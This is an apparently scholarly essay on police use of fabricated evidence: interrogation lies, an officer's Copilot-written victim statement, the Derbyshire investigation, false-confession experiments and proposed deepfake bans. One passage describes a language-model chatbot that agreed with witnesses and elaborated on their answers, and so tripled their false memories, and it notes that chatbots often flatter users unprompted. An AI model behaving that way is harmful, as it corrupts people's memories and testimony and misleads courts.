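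For children, Virginia law goes further than the 2022 bill. Under the Code of Virginia's *Custodial interrogation of a child; parental notification and contact; inadmissibility of statement*, an officer may not knowingly and intentionally lie to a child about a known material fact, before or during questioning in custody, to secure cooperation, a confession or a conviction. This covers spoken lies like the one in *Frazier* as well as false documents. False documents include those created "by any means, including artificial intelligence", if they contain a false statement, signature, seal or letterhead, or materially misrepresent a fact.

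A prosecutor could argue that a deepfake video is not a document, but that would probably not make the tactic lawful. An officer who plays a child a fake video of the crime is making a false statement about a material fact, whatever form it takes.

The remedy is weaker than the prohibition. If an officer knowingly breaks the rule, the court must exclude the child's statement unless the prosecution proves that the child probably made it "knowingly, intelligently, and voluntarily". Kentucky has a similar rebuttable presumption, but the state there has to address the effect of the forgery itself. Virginia prosecutors have to prove little more than the Constitution already requires, to the same standard, whenever a defendant contests a confession made in custody. A judge who reasoned as the *Arthur* court did could find that an officer had broken the statute and still admit the confession.

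The statute also excludes many of the people on whom police are likely to use forgeries. Paul Cayward was nineteen and came to his interview voluntarily, and either fact would have put him outside it. In Virginia Beach, the police department's own order protects adult suspects, but the department can change it.

### A victim's statement written for the highest sentence

In May 2024 Jerome Gibson kicked his way into a house in Langwith Junction, Derbyshire, where his former partner was staying. He picked up a kitchen knife, and she fled onto the roof of an extension with her baby. Gibson admitted threatening a person with a knife, two counts of criminal damage and, from a separate incident, inflicting grievous bodily harm on a police officer. His plea deal left out a charge of controlling and coercive behaviour. In January 2026 a judge at Nottingham Crown Court sentenced him to 44 months (West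 Bridgford Wire, *Abuser who forced ex-partner to flee on to roof with baby*, 2026).

The prosecution had relied on a victim personal statement, in which a victim tells the court how a crime has affected her. Gibson sought permission to appeal, partly on the ground that a police officer had used AI to prepare the statement. The barristers Dolan and Hill (2026) report in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* that the officer uploaded a transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. The officer asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", focused on the knife offence but also covering the abuse as a whole.

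The officer also wanted the statement to meet the "higher harm category" for sentencing, and quoted from the sentencing guideline. English judges use such guidelines to set a starting point for the sentence, based on the harm done and the offender's culpability. The officer told Copilot that the goal was "to achieve the highest sentence" and to make "a judge or reader weep".

The sentencing judge seems to have recognised the statement as advocacy. The judge relied on only two facts, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her, and the victim had said both in her interview. On 22 September 2026 the Court of Appeal accepted that the AI had not invented these facts and held that the statement had not increased the sentence, so this ground of appeal failed. The court nonetheless called the officer's conduct "deplorable". It said that police must never produce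 witness evidence this way, and that nobody should rely on such evidence in a criminal case.

Gibson lost on this point because the sentencing judge had been alert. In the Arizona case, the trial judge took words imagined by the victim's sister as the victim's own, and the appeal court vacated the sentence. The English officer had also made the fabrication easier to spot by asking for a tear-jerking statement. If the officer had asked for the short, plain sentences of a frightened person, the judge might have noticed nothing, and the Court of Appeal would have found it much harder to say that the statement had made no difference.

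After the hearing, police gave the victim's statement more weight than the Court of Appeal later did. In a comment that did not mention AI, they said the sentence reflected the victim's whole ordeal, which her statement had shown to the court. Gibson had not been convicted of controlling behaviour, so the victim's account of that ordeal was the part of the statement that most needed to come from her alone.

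Police officers in England often write witness statements, and may properly take an account by telephone, write it up and read it back. Dolan and Hill explain that the statement must reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and keep to facts, and that the witness must read or hear it and sign it as true. On their reading, the court objected to the corruption of the evidence, and AI was only the means. That seems right in principle, but AI still matters in practice because writing a moving statement by hand takes skill and time, whereas a chatbot would let the same officer produce one for every case.

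Dolan and Hill do not explain how Gibson's lawyers learned of the prompt. Its exact wording survived, which made the case unusually easy to judge because the officer had typed out the intention to slant the statement. Officers who slant statements by hand seldom leave such a record.

### The Derbyshire investigation

Derbyshire Constabulary confirmed in June 2026 that it had opened a criminal investigation into one of its officers. The suspected offence is perverting the course of justice, which covers acts intended to interfere with the justice system, such as fabricating evidence. The officer allegedly used AI systems to create "evidential material in a number of cases", according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). At that point the force had moved the officer off frontline duties but had not made any arrests or named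 the officer. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) reported that the case came to light through concerns raised inside the force.

The details reported so far concern written documents, although headlines about AI-generated evidence may suggest fake photographs or recordings. Irish Legal News' *Police officer suspended after allegedly using AI to bias evidence* relays claims from unnamed sources that a detective used a chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, aiming to secure the outcomes the detective wanted. The claims are unproved. If they are true, the documents may have been mostly accurate but slanted, like the statement in Gibson's case.

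The two matters may be connected. Rayo's *Man jailed after breaking police officer's shoulder in Nottingham* notes that Derbyshire Constabulary investigated Gibson's knife offences. By the time of Gibson's appeal, the officer who had used Copilot was off frontline duties and under investigation over that case and others. These similarities do not prove that the same officer is involved, and the Court of Appeal's findings about one statement prove nothing about the other Derbyshire cases.

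The Crown Prosecution Service, which handles most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, said it was working with the police and "engaging with" defence teams and courts that the conduct might have affected (Murphy-Johns, *Police officer being investigated 'for using AI to create evidential material'*, 2026). Irish Legal News reports that several rape convictions are under review. In the latest report, dated 22 October, the officer had been suspended and the allegations were still under investigation (Cedar News, *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England*, 2026).

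The risk to a conviction depends on which documents, if any, the officer is found to have slanted. Courts normally consider a victim's statement about the effects of a crime after a verdict or guilty plea, so a slanted one would mainly put the sentence in doubt. A slanted case summary could have influenced the decision to charge, though a jury would not ordinarily rely on it. The conviction would be in much greater danger if the officer altered a complainant's account of the rape itself. A woman who had told the truth might then have to give evidence again because of what the officer did.

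### Intent, audience and discovery

The Virginia Beach officers set out to deceive suspects and also deceived a court, apparently by accident. The officer in Gibson's case meant to deceive the judge from the start. In Derbyshire, the alleged targets were prosecutors and courts. These differences affect blame, because American law often tolerates lying to a suspect, while no legal system tolerates a police officer secretly shaping evidence to get a higher sentence. They matter less for the defendant, who may stay in jail because of a forged certificate whether or not anyone meant the judge to see it.

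A detective's good intentions therefore give only limited reassurance that an interrogation deepfake will stay out of court. Suppose a detective in the petrol station case makes a fake security video only for the interview and saves it in the case folder. A year later, a colleague preparing the file for trial finds a clip that seems to show the defendant at the counter with a gun. Neither the colleague nor the prosecutor has any reason to doubt it.

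The fabrications also came to light in different ways. In Virginia Beach, they were exposed by records at the laboratory whose name the officers had used. In Derbyshire, people within the force reportedly exposed them. The sentencing judge in Gibson noticed that the statement was overwritten, but this did not show that a chatbot had written it, and the appeal depended on the prompt.

Checking with the supposed source, as the Virginia prosecutor did by asking the laboratory for a certified copy, would also expose some synthetic media. A prosecutor who doubted a security video could ask the shop for the original recording. This works only if someone asks and the supposed source is independent of the police. If the police claimed to have made the recording themselves, such as a secretly taped call between two suspects, there might be no outside source to ask. A victim's statement can be checked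 with the victim, but if she has signed a statement built from her own interview, she may see little in it to correct.

### Labels on AI-written police reports

Some American states now require police to disclose when they write with AI. These laws are aimed mainly at software that drafts officers' reports, often from body-camera audio. A 2025 Utah law requires a notice on any police report written wholly or partly with generative AI, and the report's author must certify that they checked it for accuracy. California's SB 524, passed the same year, also requires a notice and a signed verification. Under that law, agencies must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on.

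These rules would not have caught the Virginia Beach forgeries, which officers made without AI and for use in the interview room. They would probably not have caught the statement in Gibson's case either. California's rule applies to police reports, and a victim's statement is not obviously one. Even if it were, the officer could have certified the facts as accurate, since they came largely from the victim's interview. The problem was what the officer had asked for, which a notice that AI helped write the document would not reveal. An officer who set out to deceive could also leave the notice off.

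Disclosure would help more with the Derbyshire allegations, if they are true. A case summary for prosecutors is much closer to a police report, and a notice on it would at least have given a prosecutor reason to ask how the officer produced it. California's requirement to keep drafts is probably more useful than its notice requirement, because the drafts can be compared with the final version. It would be even more useful if it expressly covered the officer's prompts, since the prompt was the evidence of wrongdoing in Gibson's case.

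Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* reports that forces in England and Wales have been instructed to pause some uses of generative AI, including the preparation of court statements. Concern about errors as well as slant prompted the pause. West Midlands Police had already used information generated by Copilot in material about a proposed ban on supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv.

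The Court of Appeal has also asked police chiefs, prosecutors and the committee that writes the rules of criminal procedure to make permanent rules on AI in criminal cases. It made the request in *R v FGD*, reported by the Law Gazette. The trial judge had halted a rape trial after learning that the complainant had used AI to help her prepare for court, and the Court of Appeal reversed that decision.

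Dolan and Hill suggest a quick change to the declaration of truth that witnesses sign, so that they also confirm the statement is their own and not AI's. This would suit witnesses who write their own statements. But in a case like Gibson's, the victim signs the declaration and may not know that an officer used a chatbot, so the officer who prepared the statement would have to sign one too.

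## Experiments on false evidence, false memory and false confession

Judges Shearing and Minton disagreed about whether an innocent person would hold out against false proof of his guilt. Since 1996, psychologists have tested this by accusing students of things they had not done. False evidence clearly makes innocent students more likely to sign a confession. It is much harder to say how often this happens in police stations, or whether a deepfake would do more damage than a spoken lie.

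Psychologists distinguish two kinds of false confession that interrogators can draw out. In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows he is innocent but confesses because he wants the questioning to stop or thinks denial will make things worse. In an internalised false confession, he comes to believe, at least for a while, that he did it. Minton had the compliant kind in mind, though Gray's confession looks more like the internalised kind.

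### The forbidden key

*The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (Kassin and Kiechel, 1996) describes an experiment presented to students as a test of reaction times. Each student typed letters that another person read aloud. The experimenter warned them not to touch the ALT key because it would crash the computer. The researchers had arranged for the computer to crash anyway, and when it did, the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. None had pressed it, and all denied it at first. The person reading the letters, who was secretly working for the researchers, then said either that she had seen the student hit the key or that she had not seen what happened. The experimenter then wrote out a confession and asked the student to sign it.

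The false witness raised the share of students who signed from 48% to 94%. A second accomplice later asked the students privately what had happened, to find out whether they believed what they had signed. The share who accepted without reservation that they had hit the key was 12% without the false witness and 55% with her. Typing speed also mattered. Every student who had typed fast and then faced the false witness signed, and 65% of them believed they were guilty. Someone typing quickly can't be sure which keys they hit, so these students couldn't rule out the witness's account from memory.

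Critics object that nothing serious was at stake. Hitting a key is an accident and not a crime, a person could easily do it without noticing, and signing had few consequences for the students. These are fair points, and later researchers addressed some of them. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reviews follow-up studies in which false evidence still had its effect when confessing carried a financial penalty. The effect was especially strong among children, adolescents and sleep-deprived adults. Kassin started this line of research, but other teams ran several of the studies.

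Russano and colleagues (2005) addressed the objection about accidents by accusing students of deliberately breaking a rule of the experiment. They arranged for some of the students to break it, which let them compare how a tactic affects guilty and innocent people. They tested playing down the seriousness of the act and offering a deal, but not false evidence. Each tactic increased both true and false confessions.

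### Seeing a video and hearing about one

Courts that are split on forged evidence disagree over whether a suspect reacts differently to a lie he can see. *Innocent But Proven Guilty* (Nash and Wade, 2008) tested something close to this at the University of Warwick. Thirty students were filmed playing a computer quiz for fake money. A green tick after a correct answer meant they should take money from the "bank", and a red cross after a wrong answer meant they should pay money back. They returned two or three hours later, and the experimenter accused them of taking money after a wrong answer.

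The experimenter told half the students that a video showed them taking money after a wrong answer, and showed the other half the video. The researchers had made it from a genuine clip of the student collecting money after a correct answer, using ordinary editing software and no AI to replace the tick on the screen with a cross. An accomplice in the waiting room then got the students talking, so that the researchers could judge whether they believed the accusation.

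In a second experiment, thirty new students were accused of wrongly taking money three times. Volunteers who read a description of the experiment rated this much less plausible than a single slip. Each group in the table had fifteen students, so one student accounts for about seven percentage points.

| Students who... | One theft: told of video | One theft: saw video | Three thefts: told of video | Three thefts: saw video |
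|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the confession | 100% | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| Signed at the first request | 73% | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Believed at least partly that they had done it | 67% | 100% | 60% | 87% |
| Believed fully that they had done it | 60% | 67% | 13% | 73% |
| Guessed at or described how it had happened | 7% | 13% | 0% | 33% |

Almost everyone signed, so the experiments could not detect whether seeing the video made students more willing to sign than hearing about it. The terms probably contributed to the high rate. Students who signed would lose their £6 payment, but those who refused had to meet a professor who, the experimenter said, would probably refuse to pay them anyway. The experimenter also never accused students without mentioning a video, so Nash and Wade could not say how many would have signed on the accusation alone.

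The groups differed in what they believed. When the accusation was fairly plausible, most students fully believed it whether or not they saw the video. When it was implausible, 73% of those who saw the video fully believed it, compared with 13% of those who had only heard about the video. This suggests that people's sense that they wouldn't have done something protects them somewhat against an officer's words, but much less against footage. However, the groups were small, and the contrast between plausible and implausible accusations comes from comparing two separate experiments.

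Nash and Wade explain the result with a theory of how people judge their own memories. A falsely accused person searches his memory and finds nothing. If he is confident that he would remember the act, he takes the lack of a memory as evidence that it never happened and rejects the accusation. Hearing about a video may shake that confidence. Seeing the video also gives him evidence other than his own memory. One student told the accomplice that she didn't remember taking the money, "but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear".

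Pictures don't always persuade better than words, though. Garry and Wade had reported in 2005 that written descriptions of an event that never happened produced more false beliefs than doctored photographs. The Warwick students also had less reason for suspicion than people have now. Half of a separate group of 66 volunteers had edited digital media, yet neither of the two students who saw the video and became suspicious of the experiment suggested that anyone had altered the video, though a student today might well do so.

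Fabricated video can also lead people to give false witness statements. Wade, Green and Nash (2010), in *Can fabricated evidence induce false eyewitness testimony?*, had 60 students play the gambling game beside an accomplice posing as their partner, then falsely told them that the partner had cheated. Some saw a doctored video of the cheating, some were only told that a video existed, and the rest heard nothing about one. The researchers asked them to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating, and warned that it could be used in disciplinary action against the partner. Those who saw the video were three times as likely to sign as those in either other group. According to the University of Warwick's *Fake video dramatically alters eyewitness accounts*, almost half of those shown the fake footage were prepared to believe it over what they had seen themselves.

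A false witness statement could be harder to remedy than a false confession. Court rulings on forged evidence mostly concern what suspects said after seeing it. If a detective shows a fake video to a bystander, the bystander may later testify sincerely to what the video showed, and the jury won't hear about the video unless the defence finds out about it.

### Evidence that nobody has examined yet

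Police can put pressure on an innocent suspect without claiming to have evidence against him. In a bluff, the interrogator mentions evidence that no one has examined yet, such as a knife sent to the laboratory, without claiming to know the result. This seems fairer than an outright lie because an innocent suspect should welcome a test that a guilty one should fear.

Perillo and Kassin tested the bluff in three experiments, published in 2011, and found that it made innocent people much more likely to confess. The first experiment repeated the forbidden-key test with 71 students. When the experimenter only accused them, 27% signed a confession. A false witness raised the figure to 79%. Other students heard the bluff, that a server in another room had recorded every keystroke but nobody could check it until a professor arrived, and 87% of them signed. Very few of these students thought they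 had pressed the key. In the second experiment, the bluff raised the rate from 47% to 74%, and three-quarters of those who confessed after the bluff gave it as a reason. They expected the recording to clear them, so signing seemed a harmless way to end an unpleasant situation.

In the third experiment, some students had broken a rule against sharing answers. The bluff was the claim that a technician would retrieve a hidden camera's footage in a few hours.

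| | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation only | 87% | 0% |
| Accusation and bluff | 93% | 50% |

In this experiment, a signed confession reliably identified a guilty student without the bluff, but when the bluff was used there were fewer than two true confessions for every false one. The bluff added very few true confessions, though there was little room for an increase because nearly all the guilty students confessed without it.

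In its *Research Review* (2011), John E. Reid and Associates, the firm behind the best-known American interrogation method, disputed the third experiment. It objected that the students signed a prepared statement instead of describing what they had done, and that the experimenter had assured them they would not get into trouble if the camera cleared them. The firm argued that a court would throw out a confession that police had obtained with such a promise.

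The objection about the promise has some merit. When students in the bluff group refused to sign, the experimenter told them that they obviously would not get into trouble if the footage cleared them, and this probably raised the 50% figure. The assurance doesn't explain the first two experiments, where the bluff raised the rate without it.

Some real suspects have reasoned as the students did. Kassin and colleagues cite Jeffrey Deskovic, who falsely confessed to a rape and murder after police told him during a six-hour interrogation that they had DNA from the scene to test. He later said that he was afraid, told them what they wanted to hear, and "thought it was all going to be O.K. in the end". The DNA test excluded him, but a jury convicted him anyway, and he spent sixteen years in prison.

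Interrogators can bluff without fabricating evidence, and the evidence they mention may even be real. A detective whose department forbids fake videos could still tell a suspect that software is sharpening the petrol station's footage and will soon show the robber's face.

### Interrogations and exonerations

Police lies about evidence are common in North America. In a survey of more than 630 detectives in the United States and Canada, cited by The Jury Expert, 92% reported having used false evidence ploys. In a study published in 1996, Richard Leo watched 182 interrogations, some in person and some on videotape, and saw detectives use false evidence in 30% of them. Suspects confessed or made a damaging admission in 83% of those cases, compared with 78% of the cases in which detectives confronted them with true evidence.

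This comparison can't establish that false evidence works better, or even that it works. Thirty percent of 182 is about 55 interrogations, so the five-point gap is about three suspects. Detectives also chose whom to lie to. They may have lied mainly to people who already seemed close to confessing, or when they had no real evidence. Many interrogations included several tactics, so the same confession could count as a success for true evidence, false evidence and flattery. Leo also had no way to tell which confessions were true.

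Records of wrongful convictions include confessions that turned out to be false. The National Registry of Exonerations, an American database, had recorded more than 3,600 exonerations by 2024, according to Kassin and colleagues. The wrongly convicted person had confessed in 13% of them, or roughly 470 cases, and in 23% of the homicide cases. A European registry that opened in 2024 lists 136 exonerations in 20 countries, and 37% of them involved false confessions.

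These figures prove that innocent people confess to serious crimes when much is at stake, which no experiment could establish, but they don't measure how often this happens. The registries leave out people whom police released before trial, and most of those who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and whose cases no one reviewed again. Homicides get more scrutiny than thefts, so errors in homicide cases are more likely to come to light. The headline percentages also don't show how many of the confessions followed a lie about evidence.

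The recorded cases suggest that false evidence rarely works alone. Drizin and Leo studied 125 proven false confessions. In the 47 cases where they knew the length of the interrogation, the average was 16.3 hours, while most interrogations in the United States and Britain last between half an hour and two hours. Exhaustion could make a suspect more likely to accept a false report or video, but it could also produce a confession without one. Gray had faced both exhaustion and false evidence when he confessed, as had many of the people in these records.

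### Experiments with AI-made material

The studies described so far used spoken lies or hand-edited footage. A few recent experiments have used AI, though not to extract confessions. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a set of photographs. After an unrelated task, each person saw either the same photographs, AI-edited versions, short AI videos generated from the originals, or short AI videos generated from the edited versions. The last group reported about twice as many false memories of the original photographs as people who saw the unaltered photographs again, and were more confident in those false memories.

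In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a related team used AI as the interviewer. Two hundred people watched a video of a crime. Three groups then answered questions about it, some of which assumed false details. One group filled in a survey, one talked to a chatbot with a fixed script, and one talked to a chatbot running on a large language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with people's answers and elaborate on them. A control group answered no misleading questions. The generative chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. A week later the number had not fallen.

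The chatbot was following instructions, and a police force that used one to take statements would presumably not give it the same ones. But chatbots often agree with their users without being told to, and one that praises a witness for a mistaken answer is dangerous even if nobody means to deceive her.

Neither team accused the participants of anything. People in the image study misremembered pictures they had seen, which is very different from misremembering their own conduct. No published experiment appears to have shown a deepfake to someone in a mock interrogation. The closest match is the Warwick video, a modest forgery because the student really had sat at that desk and picked up that money. A deepfake that invented the whole scene might look more conclusive but be easier to reject. Psychologists could test this now, at least with minor accusations, by giving one group an AI-made clip,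 a second a spoken claim and a third a bare accusation.

### Whether innocent people trust their own knowledge

Interrogation trainers have long replied to this research that an innocent person knows what he did and will trust that knowledge over any evidence police claim to have. Reid argued in 2011 that an innocent suspect told that his fingerprints are on the murder weapon would immediately realise that the evidence could not exist, or that someone had manufactured it, and would resist more firmly.

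The Warwick results partly support this. When the accusation was implausible, only two of the fifteen students who merely heard about a video fully believed the accusation, but fourteen signed. The trainers' reply overlooks compliant confessions, in which suspects confess while still knowing they are innocent. In the second bluff experiment, more than half of the students signed, yet 94% of those whose interviews the researchers could analyse expressed some certainty that they were innocent.

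Suspects may also find it hard to believe that police would invent evidence. Kassin and colleagues describe Roman Zadorov, a murder suspect in Israel. Detectives told him that the victim's blood was on his toolbox and clothes, and he said this was impossible. That night he asked his cellmate whether police can make up evidence. The cellmate, an undercover detective, said they wouldn't. Zadorov confessed, and a court later overturned his conviction.

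Other suspects have no clear memory to rely on. Gary Gauger found his parents stabbed to death on the family farm in Illinois. Detectives falsely told him that they had found bloody clothes in his bedroom and that he had failed a polygraph, and he concluded that he must have killed his parents during an alcoholic blackout. He spent five years in prison and was later pardoned.

The laboratory percentages don't transfer directly to police stations. Students who sign away £6 are probably readier to sign than a murder suspect would be, because they risk far less, but probably less ready than they would be after sixteen hours kept isolated and awake. Comparisons between groups are more likely to hold. A 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), which Kassin and colleagues cite, found that the odds of a false confession were 2.88 times as high with false evidence as with direct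 questioning. At that ratio, if one innocent suspect in ten would confess under direct questioning, about one in four would with false evidence. If only one in a thousand would, the figure with false evidence would be about three in a thousand. Nobody knows which starting figure is closer to the truth, because police often never learn which of the people they questioned were innocent.

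## Proposals to ban AI-generated evidence from the interrogation room

Several American legal scholars want to ban deepfakes from interrogation rooms before police start using them. They disagree about who should impose the ban and how much it should cover. They also have to explain why a detective could still falsely tell a suspect that his DNA was at the scene but could not show him a fake video.

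### Logan's case for a ban

A confession fails the voluntariness test only if police coerced the suspect rather than merely persuading him, so Logan has to show that a very convincing fake is a form of coercion. He relies on *Aleman v. Village of Hanover Park*, a 2011 opinion by Judge Posner. An officer had falsely told Aleman that doctors had ruled out every explanation for a baby's fatal injuries except shaking. Aleman had shaken the child gently and, having no medical expertise, concluded that he must have been the cause. Posner wrote that such lies destroy "the information required for a rational choice" about confessing. Logan argues that a deepfake does the same, and more effectively than older forgeries because people can rarely tell that it is fake.

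Aleman could not know what had killed the child, just as a suspect cannot know whether a tape of his friend betraying him is real. The analogy is weaker when the fake shows the suspect himself. The lie in *Aleman* was spoken, so Posner's reasoning supports a much wider ban than the one Logan proposes.

Logan's next premise is that people don't expect the police to fabricate evidence. He cites a 2010 study in which a majority of recent offenders wrongly believed that police may not lie about having an eyewitness. Someone who believes that is unlikely to suspect that a video is fake. A ban would make the belief largely correct for deepfakes, so suspects could judge the evidence they are shown with more confidence. But if an officer broke the ban, the fake would be even more convincing.

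Much of the argument concerns what happens after the confession. Guilty pleas produce well over 90% of American convictions. Prosecutors can threaten heavier charges against a defendant who refuses a deal, and their offers often expire quickly. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that prosecutors need not disclose material that would discredit their witnesses before a plea, and lower courts disagree about whether they must disclose evidence of innocence. A defence lawyer who suspected a deepfake would need an expert, who typically costs $5,000 to $15,000, and most felony defendants cannot afford one. Logan gives the example of Joseph Buffey, who took an expiring offer on his lawyer's advice and pleaded guilty to robbing and sexually assaulting an elderly woman when the prosecution already had DNA evidence that excluded him.

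Finally, Logan argues that courts reviewing one case at a time would miss most of the harm. When a defendant challenges a confession, the prosecution usually need only show that it was more likely than not voluntary, and many judges treat a waiver of *Miranda* rights as nearly settling the question. At plea hearings, judges seldom check the prosecutor's summary of the facts. Jurors in research studies recognise false evidence ploys as coercive but still give weight to the resulting confessions. Even when a trial judge wrongly admits a coerced confession, an appeal court can uphold the conviction by finding the error harmless.

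Logan concludes that courts or legislatures should bar police from creating deepfakes and presenting them to suspects. The rule would be per se, so officers would know it in advance and judges would not have to weigh the deepfake against everything else that happened in the interrogation.

Logan's points about plea bargaining weaken the case for his own remedy, because a court can exclude a confession only if somebody discovers the fake and objects. He recognizes this problem and suggests requiring police to disclose deepfakes, as some laws already do for facial recognition and for devices that imitate mobile phone masts. A duty to disclose before any plea would probably protect more defendants than excluding confessions at trial, although an officer willing to use a banned deepfake might also fail to disclose it.

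### Who would impose the ban, and on what

Hillary Farber and Anoo Vyas, law professors at the University of Massachusetts, want courts to hold that a confession is involuntary whenever police used AI-fabricated evidence to obtain it. They presented the proposal at a University of Pennsylvania symposium, as UMass Law's *Professors Farber and Vyas present at Law Symposium* (2024) reports, and published it in 2025. They also warn about software that could read a suspect's face, voice and posture during questioning and suggest the tactic most likely to work. Their rule would not cover that software, because a suggestion to the officer is not fabricated evidence. Judges would still assess the resulting confessions under the ordinary voluntariness test.

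In *Police and AI*, a student note in the *Brooklyn Law Review*, Brickey (2026) urges state legislatures to act before any police force starts using AI-generated evidence in interrogations. Healy proposes wording that Congress, the states and prosecutors' offices could adopt.

| Proposal | Who would act | What police could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Logan | Courts or legislatures | Create a deepfake and present it to a suspect |
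| Farber and Vyas | Courts | Use AI-fabricated evidence to obtain a confession |
| Brickey | State legislatures | Use AI to create false evidence for an interrogation |
| Healy | Congress, state legislatures and prosecutors | Use AI in an interrogation at all |

A constitutional ruling would be harder to undo than a statute, but a court can make one only when a suitable case arrives. If Logan is right that guilty pleas hide the ploy, Farber and Vyas might wait a long time for such a case. A legislature can act without waiting for one, and it can add recording and disclosure requirements that a court would find harder to impose in a single appeal.

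Healy's proposed amendment to the federal statute on confessions is too broad. It says that "the use of artificial intelligence during any interrogation is strictly prohibited". Read literally, this would stop an officer from using speech recognition to transcribe an interview or software to translate for a suspect who speaks no English. His model policy for prosecutors is more useful. Under it, prosecutors would refuse to rely on a confession produced with AI, even to challenge a defendant's testimony, and would hand the material to the defence.

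### Spoken lies, bluffs and hand-made fakes

Brickey opens with a case that a ban on AI evidence would not have changed, because the officers lied without using forged documents or video. In 2018 Thomas Perez told police in Fontana, California, that his father was missing. Over about seventeen hours, officers told him that his father's body was in the morgue, covered in stab wounds, and that Perez had killed him and couldn't remember it. They brought in his dog and said it would have to be put down because watching the murder had traumatised it. Perez tore out his hair, confessed, and tried to hang himself with a shoelace. His father was alive and visiting Perez's sister. The city later paid nearly $900,000 to settle Perez's lawsuit.

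Logan supports his narrower position with research on the power of fabricated images, but he overstates the evidence. In the Warwick experiment, the fake video affected what students believed more than whether they signed a confession. A better argument for singling out deepfakes is that the file still exists after the interview and can end up in front of a judge, as a forged certificate did in Virginia Beach.

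Another reason to ban only AI-generated evidence is that police do not currently rely on it. No known conviction depends on an interrogation deepfake, whereas detectives commonly lie about evidence, and police unions would fight a ban on all such lies. Logan says he is sympathetic to a broader ban, and his choice of a narrower one seems mainly practical. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model rules, went further in its 2023 principles on policing. It advised police to avoid deceptive techniques, including spoken claims about DNA and eyewitnesses, that are likely to confuse or pressure suspects in ways that make evidence less accurate.

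None of the four proposals clearly covers a bluff about evidence that nobody has examined yet, although Logan acknowledges in a footnote that bluffs are dangerous. This omission leaves a large gap in a ban meant to prevent false confessions, though it doesn't undermine one meant to keep forged files out of circulation.

Bans limited to AI also miss older methods. An officer who doctored a video with ordinary editing software, as the Warwick researchers did, would comply with a rule that mentioned only AI. Courts would also have to decide whether a photograph counts as AI-generated if an officer used an automatic tool to remove a bystander. New Jersey's rule against fabricated tangible evidence avoids both problems, as does Virginia's statute protecting children, which covers false documents made with or without AI. The simplest workable rule would forbid police to show or play any fabricated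 item to a suspect, however they made it, and would expressly include a live call in a cloned voice.

A rebuttable presumption like Kentucky's would achieve part of what a per se rule does. Logan finds it less objectionable than merely giving deepfakes extra weight in the voluntariness test, but he thinks it gives officers and judges too little guidance. An officer could still show a suspect the fake and hope that the prosecution later persuades a judge that something else caused the confession, whereas under a per se rule he knows the confession will be excluded if the fake is discovered. A per se rule would sometimes exclude a true confession from a man who would have confessed anyway, but that is a small loss while police have other ways to question him.

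### The defence of deception

*Deepfakes in Criminal Investigations* (2025) considers what responsible use by investigators would involve, rather than starting from prohibition, and calls for research on benefits as well as harms.

The best-known academic defence of police deception, *Deceptive Police Interrogation Practices* (2001) by the legal scholar Laurie Magid, predates deepfakes. Magid argued that almost every successful interrogation involves some deception and that many crimes would go unsolved without it. She thought critics had collected striking stories of false confessions without showing that such confessions were common. She wanted courts to forbid only deception that creates an unreasonable risk of an innocent person confessing, and she considered existing law largely adequate for this.

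Magid was right that nobody had measured how often false confessions occur, and nobody has measured it since. But hundreds of cases are now known, and experiments have shown that false evidence makes innocent people more likely to sign a confession. A deepfake would also be a strong candidate for a ban under her own standard. Her confidence in the voluntariness test is harder to defend. Logan cites Paul Marcus's review of twenty years of court decisions, which found that courts were highly tolerant of abusive practices. The test also failed to protect Martin Tankleff.

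In their interrogation manual, Inbau and colleagues also defend false evidence. But, as Logan points out, they concede that a false confession becomes "much more plausible" if officers also convince the suspect that he will be found guilty whatever he says and offer him leniency for cooperating. The first condition is hard to avoid in practice, since an officer shows a suspect a fake video to convince him that denial is pointless. Not all trainers defend using false evidence. According to the Innocence Project's *Illinois Becomes the First State to Ban Police from Lying to Juveniles* (2021), Illinois's law on minors follows recommendations by the International Association of Chiefs of Police and by Wicklander-Zulawski, a leading training firm.

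Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, takes a middle position. His *Lying and Confessing* (2007) would allow police to deceive a suspect only between arrest and formal charge, only when honest methods have failed, and only if the deception is not coercive. He considers a lie coercive if the same statement would be coercive if it were true. Threatening to take away a suspect's children is therefore coercive, but falsely telling him that a witness saw him is not. Under this test, police could show a deepfake wherever they could show genuine footage. Slobogin, as Logan quotes him, adds that made-up evidence probably creates less pressure than real evidence because the suspect "can often smell out the ruse".

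That last point is weak against a good deepfake, which people often fail to recognise. The comparison with genuine footage has a more serious flaw, because real footage of a man committing a robbery seldom exists unless he committed it. It therefore puts pressure almost entirely on the guilty, whereas police can make a deepfake of anyone. Slobogin's other conditions are still worth having. American police need probable cause for an arrest, so his rule would stop them from trying the same fake on a series of people against whom they had no real evidence.

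### Statutes in December 2026

American legislatures have mostly limited deception by the suspect's age. Illinois passed the first such law in 2021, by votes of 47–1 in the Senate and 114–0 in the House, with support from the state's police chiefs and prosecutors. The law, whose text appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2596* (2025), defines deception as "the knowing communication of false facts about evidence or unauthorized statements regarding leniency". It now protects people with severe or profound intellectual disabilities as well as minors. Courts must presume that a confession obtained this way in custody is inadmissible unless the state proves that it was probably voluntary. Oregon's similar law requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard. California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, Nevada, Utah and Virginia have also restricted deception of minors.

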